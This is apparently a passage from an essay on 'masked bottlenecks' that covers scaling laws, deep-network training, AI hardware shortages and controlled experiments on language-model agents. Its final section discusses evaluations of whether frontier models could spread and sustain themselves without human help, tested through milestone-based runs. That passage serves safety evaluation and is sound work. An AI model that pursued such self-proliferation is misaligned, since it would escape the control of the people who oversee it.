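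In the mid-2000s, processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly because the chips were getting too hot. Wulf and McKee had correctly predicted in 1995 that memory would fall behind processors. But their calculation compared only the growth rates of processor and memory speeds, so it could not predict that heat would slow the growth of processor speeds.

### Deep networks that got worse with more layers

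A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each containing many adjustable numbers. During training, a correction signal travels back from the output and determines how each layer's numbers change. In networks with many layers, this signal used to shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control on the way, so training never got started.

Researchers largely solved this by choosing better starting values (initialisation) and by rescaling the numbers that pass between layers (normalisation). They could then train networks with tens of layers. Deeper networks had generally been more accurate, so the obvious next step was to add more layers.

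*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compares networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The 56-layer network made more errors than the 20-layer network on both the test images and the training images.

The errors on the training images rule out the usual explanation, overfitting, in which a network that is too large for its data memorises the training images and then does badly on new ones. An overfitted network has a low training error, but this network had a higher training error than the shallower one.

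The result is strange because a 56-layer network can do anything a 20-layer one can. Copying the 20 trained layers and setting the other 36 to pass their input along unchanged would give the deeper network exactly the same error as the shallower one. So a solution at least that good existed, but the training method did not find it. He and colleagues checked that the correction signals were healthy, so the old problem had not returned. Training for three times as long did not help. They suspected that deep networks learn extremely slowly, but did not determine the cause.

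Their remedy makes "do nothing" easy to learn. Suppose a block of two layers receives x and ought to produce H(x). In a plain network the layers have to learn H directly. He and colleagues added a shortcut that carries x around the block and adds it to the result:

output = F(x) + x

The layers now have to learn only F(x) = H(x) − x, the difference between the desired output H(x) and the input x. If a block should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero, whereas in a plain block it would have to make two non-linear layers reproduce their input exactly. The basic shortcut adds no trainable parameters and almost no computation, so the comparison with plain networks is fair.

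On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the error rates were:

| | Plain network | Network with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The shortcuts made almost no difference to accuracy in the 18-layer network, but they cut the 34-layer network's error by 3.5 percentage points. Someone who had tried them only on shallow networks would have noticed faster training, but could reasonably have concluded that they did nothing for accuracy. The workshop owner would have made the same mistake about the drill if she had replaced it before the saw.

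He et al. cite two earlier reports of the problem, including one on "highway networks", which used shortcuts with adjustable gates. Those reports came from people who were already training deep networks, and the paper mentions nobody who predicted the problem before such training was possible. The problem is therefore a good candidate for a masked bottleneck, but all the networks in these experiments used normalisation, so the results do not rule out that normalisation created some of the difficulty. In the workshop example, running brackets from the old saw through the drill would settle the question. The equivalent test here is hard to carry out because very deep networks will not train without normalisation.

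Another limit appeared at greater depth. With shortcuts, the error on CIFAR-10 test images fell from 8.75 percent at 20 layers to 6.43 percent at 110. A network of 1,202 layers had a training error below 0.1 percent, but its test error rose to 7.93 percent. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million adjustable numbers and only 50,000 images to learn from. They had not tried the stronger standard remedies for overfitting, so the method might still have worked better with more than 110 layers.

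### Model size and data

By 2020, developers of language models with a fixed computing budget had to choose between training a large model on a little text and training a smaller one on a lot. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For a fixed number of operations, increasing N therefore means reducing D.

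Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best model size grows in proportion to the computing budget raised to the power 0.73. By this rule, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." Developers followed this approach and put more of their computation into model size than into data. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly fewer.

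Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer: size and text should grow at the same rate. In one of their three methods, they fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

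For a model with GPT-3's size and training data, N is 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters and D is 3 × 10¹¹ tokens. The size term, 406.4/N^0.34, is about 406.4/6,650, or 0.061. The data term, 410.7/D^0.28, is about 410.7/1,635, or 0.251. Making the model infinitely large without adding text would lower the loss by only 0.061, while training the same-sized model on unlimited text would lower it by 0.251.

Developers make finite improvements, though, so it is more useful to compare doubling the model's size with doubling the amount of training text. Either would double the cost of training, but doubling the text lowers the loss by 0.044, compared with 0.013 for doubling the model.

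The published numbers turned out to be wrong in two ways. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had noticeably inflated the data term. The program that did the original fitting had also stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The results for GPT-3's size and data change as follows:

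| Version of the fit | Size term | Data term | Gain from doubling the model | Gain from doubling the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.061 | 0.251 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Without rounding | 0.062 | 0.221 | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| Refitted | 0.059 | 0.132 | 0.013 | 0.030 |

The refit cuts the data term almost in half, but adding text still helps more than adding parameters, by a factor of 2.3 instead of 3.5. The original fit implied that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the team's other two methods gave about 20. The refit also gives about 20, which removes the inconsistency.

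In a more direct test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same computation as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and did better on most kinds of test. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, it averaged 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), following the new rule was equivalent to using 1.75 times as much computation for models on the scale of GPT-2 and 4 times as much for models on the scale of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

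Judging by the formula, data does not seem to have been a masked bottleneck here. In the refitted version, with the text held at 300 billion tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters has a size term of 0.31 and a data term of 0.13. At 175 billion parameters, the size term falls to 0.06 and the data term is unchanged. Data became the larger problem as models grew, much as writing to disk became the larger part of a program's running time once the search got faster. But the terms are added together, so extra text would have lowered the small model's loss by as much as the large model's. Developers could have seen the benefit of more data at any time if they had not relied on a mistaken estimate of how to divide the budget between model size and data.

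#### Why the earlier study missed it

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the training schedule. Developers usually shrink the training steps gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for all their models, so readings taken partway through a run came from models whose steps were still large, which made short training look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of the earlier models were very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the earlier study extrapolated from the early part of training.

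In later experiments, Pearce and Song (2024, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*) instead traced most of the difference to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding, the table a language model uses to turn each token into a list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without it. The embedding is a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a small model's.

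Pearce and Song's fitted relation is N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding. As N grows 100-fold, from 1 million to 100 million, the total grows only about 21-fold, from about 5.7 million to about 122 million. Leaving out the embedding, as Kaplan and colleagues did, therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster with the compute budget than it does. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's formula, left out the embedding and simulated models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. They got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 0.73 in the earlier study.

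They also trained five tiny models. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding parameters. Changing the training schedule moved the exponent much less, and in the opposite direction from the one Hoffmann and colleagues had expected.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the earlier result and then removed the discrepancy by correcting three things: the computing cost of the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and settings that needed adjusting for each model size. It also found that the schedule was not essential, as the other study had. The two studies weigh the causes differently, but both trace the problem to choices that distort results from small models. Kaplan and colleagues had measured accurately, but they extrapolated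 from a scale where those choices mattered to one where they did not.

Kaplan and colleagues had predicted a data limit. Their equations contradicted each other at around 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, because the recommended amount of text grew too slowly to support the predicted improvement. They estimated that reaching that point would take about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, and warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3's size and data imply about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of training computation, which is within that range, so the warning was not far off. But they took the contradiction to mean that their laws would break down at that point, and perhaps that models of this kind would reach their best performance there, and did not conclude that developers should already be getting more text.

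The newer rule has held up reasonably well as advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found errors of up to about 7 percent in the reported sizes of some of the models, but correcting them hardly changed the recommendation. The rule is weaker as a forecast of loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to training runs that used less compute and tested it on runs that used up to 50 times as much. The predictions were poor and got worse as the difference in compute grew, even though the formula described the data well when fitted to all the runs. This is a reason not to extrapolate from the formula as Kaplan and colleagues did from theirs.

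The limit also depends on what the developer wants. Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers now often train small models on far more text than this ratio calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. These developers also need to limit the cost of using the model, and training on more text helps them do so.

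### AI data centres

In 2023, companies that wanted to train large models could not buy enough of Nvidia's processors. That September, Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, which makes the chips, attributed the shortage to packaging, though most people called it a chip shortage. An AI processor has to sit next to stacks of fast memory on a shared base, and TSMC could produce the processors faster than it could assemble them into these packages. Liu said the company was meeting about 80 percent of customers' needs and expected the shortage to ease in about a year and a half.

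Demand for chip packaging had roughly tripled in a year and outgrown capacity that used to be adequate. The shortage didn't result from removing an earlier limit, so it is closer to a reverse salient, as Dedehayir describes it, than to a masked bottleneck. TSMC expanded quickly, and in January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that packaging capacity was about four times what it had been less than two years before.

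Electricity was the next bottleneck, as people in the industry had predicted. In April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in an interview that the shortage of processors was easing and that energy would limit companies before they ran out of money to spend. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called power the biggest single constraint in July 2025. A few months later, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that he was short of finished buildings with power, rather than chips, and that chips could end up sitting in storage. Eighteen months' warning was not enough to prevent the bottleneck because a new grid connection or power station can take years.

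Memory is harder to classify. In October 2025, the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said that customers had already taken its entire output for 2026. In December, the American manufacturer Micron said it would stop selling memory directly to consumers to supply larger customers. Part of the shortage is a created bottleneck. Nvidia's H100, the processor companies were competing for in 2023, carried 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and the Blackwell Ultra of 2025 carries 288. Micron had said in 2024 that this fast memory takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Improvements in AI processors have therefore taken production capacity away from memory for everything else, including the ordinary servers that data centres also need.

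Micron expected the memory shortage to last beyond 2026. If that forecast is right, memory is one of the binding limits in late 2026, though not necessarily for every company. A firm with empty, powered buildings needs processors and memory, but a firm like Nadella's Microsoft in 2025 would only have put more equipment in storage. The statements also come from interested parties. A memory maker gains when customers believe supplies will stay tight, and a cloud company short of capacity would rather blame the grid than its own planning. The statements are therefore good evidence that each shortage existed, but weaker evidence about which one mattered most.

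### What case histories cannot show

Another limit turned up in all five cases, but the cases are famous largely for that reason, so they are weak evidence that this is what normally happens. When a company replaces a slow part and everything then works well for ten years, people rarely write a history of it.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose engineers make 100 important fixes, and 20 of them run into a second limit almost immediately. Historians write up 15 of those, because they make good stories, but only 4 of the other 80. Someone who reads these 19 cases might conclude that 79 percent of important fixes quickly run into a second limit, when the true figure is 20 percent.

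Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that some problems appear only gradually, and its main example is the self-driving car. Until a car can stay in its lane, its developers cannot learn how it handles rubbish blowing across the road. Until it can handle rubbish, it will not travel far enough to meet many fire engines. One car drove into wet concrete, and people discovered that they could disable others by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. The essay also describes expected limits that never appeared. People once assumed that a computer would need to master thinking in general before it could play chess. Many assumed that a good mark in an advanced school biology exam would take substantial reasoning, but GPT-4 got one, in the essay's view, with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of facts. People remember these cases because they were surprised not to find a limit, and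 cases that surprised nobody would go unrecorded.

Retelling also makes the cases look tidier than they were. The story that the flying shuttle caused the spinning jenny has circulated since the mid-nineteenth century, probably because the sequence is so neat. The problem with deep networks is best known from the paper that solved it, while a second limit that no one overcame might be remembered only as an abandoned project.

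Even an unbiased collection of cases would need a rule about what counts, because every fix eventually meets another limit. Adding shortcuts to deep networks counts as a success when comparing 110 layers with 20, but as another case of a hidden limit when comparing 1,202 layers with 110. To find out how often masked bottlenecks occur, a researcher would have to list fixes before knowing how they turned out, write down how much improvement each should bring and by when, and then count how many fell short because of a limit that was already there.

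## Controlled experiments that remove one limit from a language model

Researchers can remove one limit from a language model, keep everything else the same and repeat the test hundreds of times, which nobody could do with the power loom. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 each removed a suspected obstacle and looked at what still went wrong.

### Following a plan for many steps

Language models can solve hard problems and still fail at long, simple tasks. Some researchers took these failures as evidence that the models cannot really reason. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models know what to do but make mistakes while doing it. To test this, they gave the models the necessary knowledge and a plan, so that the models only had to carry out the plan.

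The model gets a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If the total is 57 and the next word's number is −31, the right answer is 26. The model doesn't have to plan, because each word determines the next step, and the list contains every fact it needs.

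Sinha and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the share of runs in which every total so far was right fell below 50 percent within 15 turns, even for the best model, Qwen3-32B.

#### How a small error rate limits a long task

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. As in Kremer's model, the probabilities multiply, so it completes H steps without an error with probability p^H. To find the longest task it can complete with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides. That gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

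H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50 percent chance of success, ln(s) is −0.693. If p is 0.99, ln(p) is −0.01005 and H is about 69 steps. If p is 0.999, ln(p) is −0.0010005 and H is about 693 steps.

| Accuracy on one step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the longest manageable task ten times longer, though the gain looks trivial on a one-step test. When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the task length H at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles H.

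The formula assumes constant accuracy, but Qwen3-32B must have become less accurate during this experiment. At a constant step accuracy, it would have fallen below 50 percent by turn 15 only if that accuracy were about 95.5 percent or less, and its accuracy on the first turn was much higher.

#### Self-conditioning

The decline had two likely causes, the growing length of the conversation and the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated these by replacing the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any decline since the first turn must come from length, and if accuracy falls further as they add errors, the errors are also lowering it.

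Both effects appeared. Sinha and colleagues call the harm from errors self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. They suggest this happens because developers train language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

Larger models overcame only one of the two problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

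Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not have this problem. When Sinha and colleagues switched on this "thinking" mode in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that the training rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software deletes the working from earlier turns, so the model starts fresh each time. Models without thinking also improved when they could see only the most recent turns.

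Simpler remedies did not work as well. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their steps, without the special training, still self-conditioned. Asking models to recheck the total on every turn helped some at first, but it filled up their available space and introduced new arithmetic errors.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried could not handle more than six words. With written reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. On a one-step test, they would have scored 99.99 and 99.95 percent, a difference few people would have noticed.

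The task is artificial, with only one correct path and no credit for repairing a mistake, which agents can often do in real work. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker because an agent may repeat a mistake for other reasons.

#### Results on newer models

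Later work supports the view that keeping track is harder than the individual steps. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) had an agent add up numbers from a chain of 120 links. The agent was right in 26 of 30 runs when it updated a written total at each link, but in only 7 of 30 when it had all the numbers in front of it and added them at the end. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the Qwen3 models again on an easier task, adding 1 to a written counter. The models kept the counter correctly at lengths where the running sum had failed. Inserting extra blocks of text harmed the counter far more than it harmed the work on each item.

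Thinking protects a model from some kinds of error in its context, including those that cause self-conditioning, but not from all of them. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to the problem they were about to solve and told them to check it first. On difficult problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 52 to 18 percent. GPT-5 fell only from 88.8 to 88.1 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro did not fall at all, though both lost about four to six points on problems from the following year's contest. Telling open-weight models that the solution was wrong did not restore their performance on most of the tests. These solutions contained a whole line of faulty reasoning about the same problem, whereas the Qwen3 models in the self-conditioning experiment had seen only wrong totals from earlier turns.

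Recent models still do worse on longer tasks. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on chains of logical deductions. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to a depth of 16 and then declined, while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was close to chance at a depth of 22. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on one group of tasks fell to about a fifth of its original level by 13 steps. The score fell much less when the model ran in OpenAI's Codex coding tool. Neither benchmark supplies the plan, so these declines could come from planning as well as execution.

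### Using information the model can already find

By 2025, many models could accept inputs of 100,000 tokens or more, but they often gave worse answers when the input was long. The usual explanation was that they failed to retrieve the relevant passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long inputs would still lead to worse answers when retrieval succeeded.

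They split each short problem into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the input, where models find it most easily, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between it and the question. The problems covered school mathematics, exam questions, programming and adding up three of 50 listed variables. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact matches as correct.

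Du and colleagues report drops in accuracy of 13.9 to 85 percentage points in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The largest drop was Llama's on the variable sums, from 96 to 11 percent, but its exact recitation also fell by 17 points there. The exam questions give clearer evidence, because Llama's share of correct answers fell from 63 to 39 percent even though it could recite 97 percent of the questions exactly, with or without the essays.

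The essays might simply have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with filler that carried less and less information. These are Llama's results on the exam questions with 30,000 extra tokens:

| Filler | Change in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | −24.2 |
| Blank spaces between evidence and question | −20.2 |
| Blank spaces before both, with evidence and question together | −19.4 |
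| Hidden tokens between evidence and question | −21.1 |

When the filler tokens were hidden, the model could use only the same words as in the short version, at different positions. Distraction therefore explains just a few points of the loss. Du and colleagues connect the rest to earlier findings that training leaves models biased towards some positions.

In the proposed remedy, the model first recites the evidence, then answers in a new conversation that contains only the recited evidence and the question. On school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. Some of the gain may not come from the shorter input, because the method also raised the score from 70.6 to 76.2 percent without filler.

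The remedy also shows how one weakness can hide another. On a standard benchmark where the evidence is harder to find, it raised GPT-4o's score by up to four points, but the small open models did worse with it because they recited the wrong material. Anyone who had tried shortening the input only on those models would have concluded that length was not a problem.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on the exam questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school mathematics. Claude apparently lost 68 points on the exam questions, but the published table gives it identical figures on two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues did not measure recitation in these models, which sometimes refused to recite, and ran each experiment only once.

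*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) reports a related effect in newer reasoning models when passages of Shakespeare came before a problem. Qwen3.5-27B's score on olympiad mathematics fell from 74.5 to 67.8 percent, and it wrote 43 percent less reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's score on science questions fell from 78 to 58 percent, and it wrote about two thirds less. Gemini 3 Flash lost 2.5 points on the mathematics, but its science score did not fall.

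To find out why, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had almost finished, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. The model stopped reasoning in 46 percent of cases with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the problem, and in 21 percent without it. Without the irrelevant text, it also more often wrote words such as "wait" and "but" that usually introduce a check. The reasoning up to the cut was the same in both conditions, so the irrelevant text must have made the model less likely to check its work.

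Input length affects some abilities more than others. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B found a passage with perfect accuracy in an input of 28,000 tokens, but at 16,000 tokens it followed a variable through six steps in only about 30 percent of trials. Reasoning can also make retrieval worse. According to *RecaLLM* (2026), models were worse at looking up an item after solving a mathematics problem than when looking it up directly, although their mathematics stayed accurate.

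### Helping an agent reach the step under test

In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) recorded exposure in every run of a set of simulated security exercises on closed test systems. In the main exercise, the agent must find a piece of information, complete a fixed number of other steps and then use the information. The exercise is meant to test whether the agent can still use something it learned much earlier, so exposure begins once the information appears in the agent's log.

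Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 15. In nine of its ten failures, Flash never found the information it needed to reuse. It found the information in the other six runs and completed five of them, so what looked like trouble reusing information was mostly a failure to find it.

Shao and colleagues then ran rescue tests. They first gave the agent the information again at the later step, but only two of five pairs of runs got that far, and those succeeded with or without the help. So the researchers moved the rescue earlier. Judging from the logs, Flash seemed to be trying to connect to some of the services in the wrong way, so they told it which kind of connection each service used, but not where the information was or what to do with it.

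Any message might change what an agent does, so they also wrote a placebo message of the same length with no useful content. They prepared 92 versions of the exercise and ran each one three times, once with the rescue message, once with the placebo and once with no message. They fixed the messages, the order of the runs and the main outcome in advance.

Software faults spoiled five placebo runs, leaving 87 pairs. Exposure was 65.5 percent with the placebo and 95.4 percent with the rescue message. In 29 pairs the model found the information only in the rescue run, and in 3 pairs only in the placebo run. If the message made no difference, each of those 32 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur about three times in a million.

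The share of completed runs rose almost as much, from 64.4 to 94.3 percent, so there was a lot of room for improvement. With the rescue message, Flash found the information in nearly every version and completed 86 of the 88 runs in which it found it. Its success after finding the information was therefore not limited to the easier versions.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemini 3.7 Flash without changing anything else:

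| | 2.5 Flash, placebo | 2.5 Flash, rescue | 3.7 Flash, placebo | 3.7 Flash, rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the information | 65.5% | 95.4% | 98.9% | 79.1% |
| Completed the exercise | 64.4% | 94.3% | 44.0% | 30.8% |

The newer model hardly needed help to find the information, and the message made it worse at finding it, for unknown reasons. In 19 pairs only the placebo run found the information, and in 1 pair only the rescue run did, so this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Completed runs also fell, from 44.0 to 30.8 percent, but that drop could be due to chance.

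Over all three conditions, 3.7 Flash completed only 36 percent of the runs in which it found the information, compared with 98 percent for 2.5 Flash. The rescue test showed that 2.5 Flash did not have this weakness in the later steps, so better discovery had not uncovered a hidden limit. Google had replaced the whole model, which changed more than its ability to find information.

The cause of the later failures is also unknown. The newer model may be worse at those steps, or it may be a poor fit for the test software, which Shao and colleagues deliberately kept the same. For example, their limit of 1,024 tokens per reply would affect a model more if it tends to write longer replies, but they did not test this.

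### Interrupting an agent that is about to fail

Interrupting only the runs that are going wrong would seem better than sending a rescue message to every run, but it requires knowing which runs those are. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, called a critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic would rate the step from the failing run as riskier about 94 percent of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning.

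Although these predictions were good, the interruptions usually hurt performance. On HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several articles, the best version left GLM-4.7 unchanged at 70.3 percent and lowered Qwen-3-8B from 57.0 to 54.7 percent. MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0 to 38.5 percent.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. Let p be the share of runs that fail without interruptions. Let r be the share of those failures that interruptions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. Then

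change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Interruptions produce a net gain only if p is greater than d/(r + d), where p is the agent's failure rate without them, r is the share of failures they turn into successes, and d is the share of successes they turn into failures. In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the time, r was about 12 percent, and d was about 56 percent. At those values of r and d, interruptions should help if the agent fails more than 82 percent of the time. The predicted gain for Qwen-3-8B is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised success from 5.8 to 8.6 percent.

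They also worked out how much a perfect critic would help on HotPotQA if it interrupted only the runs that were going to fail. The gains were 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. These ceilings are low because the agents seldom recover after an interruption. A perfect critic never interrupts successful runs, so d is zero and the gain is p × r. Qwen-3-8B failed 43 percent of the time, so a gain of 7.7 points means it recovered in 18 percent of the runs that would have failed. The figures for the other two agents are 16 and 11 percent. Vasudev and colleagues attribute the low ceilings to the harm done by interrupting an agent partway through, but that harm cannot include damage to successful runs.

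The real critic lowered the success rate because it disrupted runs that were already on course to succeed. All the damage that Vasudev and colleagues traced came from interruptions in the first two steps of these runs. In one run, Qwen-3-8B correctly answered 1974 straight away, but after three interruptions it searched further and changed its answer to 2004. The same agent succeeded 57 percent of the time when left alone, 51 percent when the critic interrupted it, and 49 percent when it was interrupted at random as often as the critic did, so most of the harm came from interrupting at all.

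Choosing between finished runs avoids this problem. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would raise success by 11 points for two of the agents and by 6.7 points for GLM-4.7. These gains also assume perfect judgement, and the method requires a second run for each task.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether better advice helps agents recover more often. When the agent's own model wrote a specific explanation of what might be wrong, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7 to 54.0 percent, still below its rate without interruptions, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7 to 24.7 percent. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in agents built on small models, which repeat an action they have just seen fail. Deleting the failed attempt removes the example the agent might copy, but also the information about what went wrong.

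### Which weaknesses were already there

Three of the four studies found a weakness the model already had, while the fourth, by Shao and colleagues, found one that differed between generations.

| Study | Obstacle removed | What limited results next | Already there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Missing knowledge and planning | Errors over many steps | Yes |
| Du and colleagues | Poor retrieval | Length of the input | Yes |
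| Shao and colleagues | Difficulty finding the information | Very little in 2.5 Flash, later steps in 3.7 Flash | Not in 2.5 Flash |
| Vasudev and colleagues | Wrong predictions of failure | Agents' poor recovery | Yes |

An existing weakness is a masked bottleneck only if something hides its effect. Long inputs had been lowering scores all along, and researchers could see this but blamed retrieval, so this was mostly misdiagnosis rather than masking. Length was masked only where retrieval was so poor that shortening the input did not help, as with the small open models. Anyone who ran long tasks could also see errors over many steps. These errors were masked only for people who relied on one-step tests, where the models scored close to 100 percent.

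The agents' poor recovery is a clearer example of a masked bottleneck. It affects results only when someone tries to correct the agent, and if the critic is inaccurate, a small gain would seem to result from the critic's errors. The harm to successful runs is a created bottleneck, because it exists only when someone interrupts the agent.

These findings can also go out of date quickly. A developer who upgraded from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash and kept the rescue message, believing the old problem still needed fixing, would have lowered exposure by about 20 points.

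## Whether evaluations can find the next bottleneck in advance

In the experiments on language models, researchers already suspected a particular obstacle. Developers often have no such guess, only a benchmark score and failed runs, most of which stopped at the current limit. To learn what will limit an agent next, they have to get it past that limit before anyone has fixed it. They can start the agent partway through a task, give it hints, correct the output of one component, remove several limits together, or work harder to elicit the model's best performance.

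### Starting the agent partway through a task

Developers whose safety policies rely on evaluations need to know how close a model is to completing dangerous tasks, even if it fails every attempt. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced this problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which included tests of whether a model could spread and sustain itself without human help.

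*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that Phuong and colleagues used. The evaluators divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. For each milestone, they run the agent ten times from the situation it would be in if it had already passed the earlier ones. They then combine the results into an estimate for the whole task.

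Every run now includes an attempt at the milestone under test, so a weakness at the fourth milestone shows up even in an agent that would never get past the first in an ordinary run. Scoring milestones in ordinary runs reveals less. In *DataClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial data analysis, a language model reads the record of a failed run and looks for the earliest milestone the agent missed, called the "break point". This takes little effort and locates the bottleneck in each run, but it gives little evidence of how the agent would have done after that point.

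The "Implement paper" task in the 2024 study had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. A developer who got either model past the first milestone would therefore have had little reason to expect it to pass the second.

Ten failures are weak evidence about any single milestone. An agent that succeeds 31 percent of the time will fail all ten attempts about one time in 40, so the true success rate at one of the later milestones could have been fairly high. The evidence about the whole chain is stronger because the agent has to pass all four milestones. Phuong and colleagues put the chance that one complete trial would succeed below 1 in 2,700.

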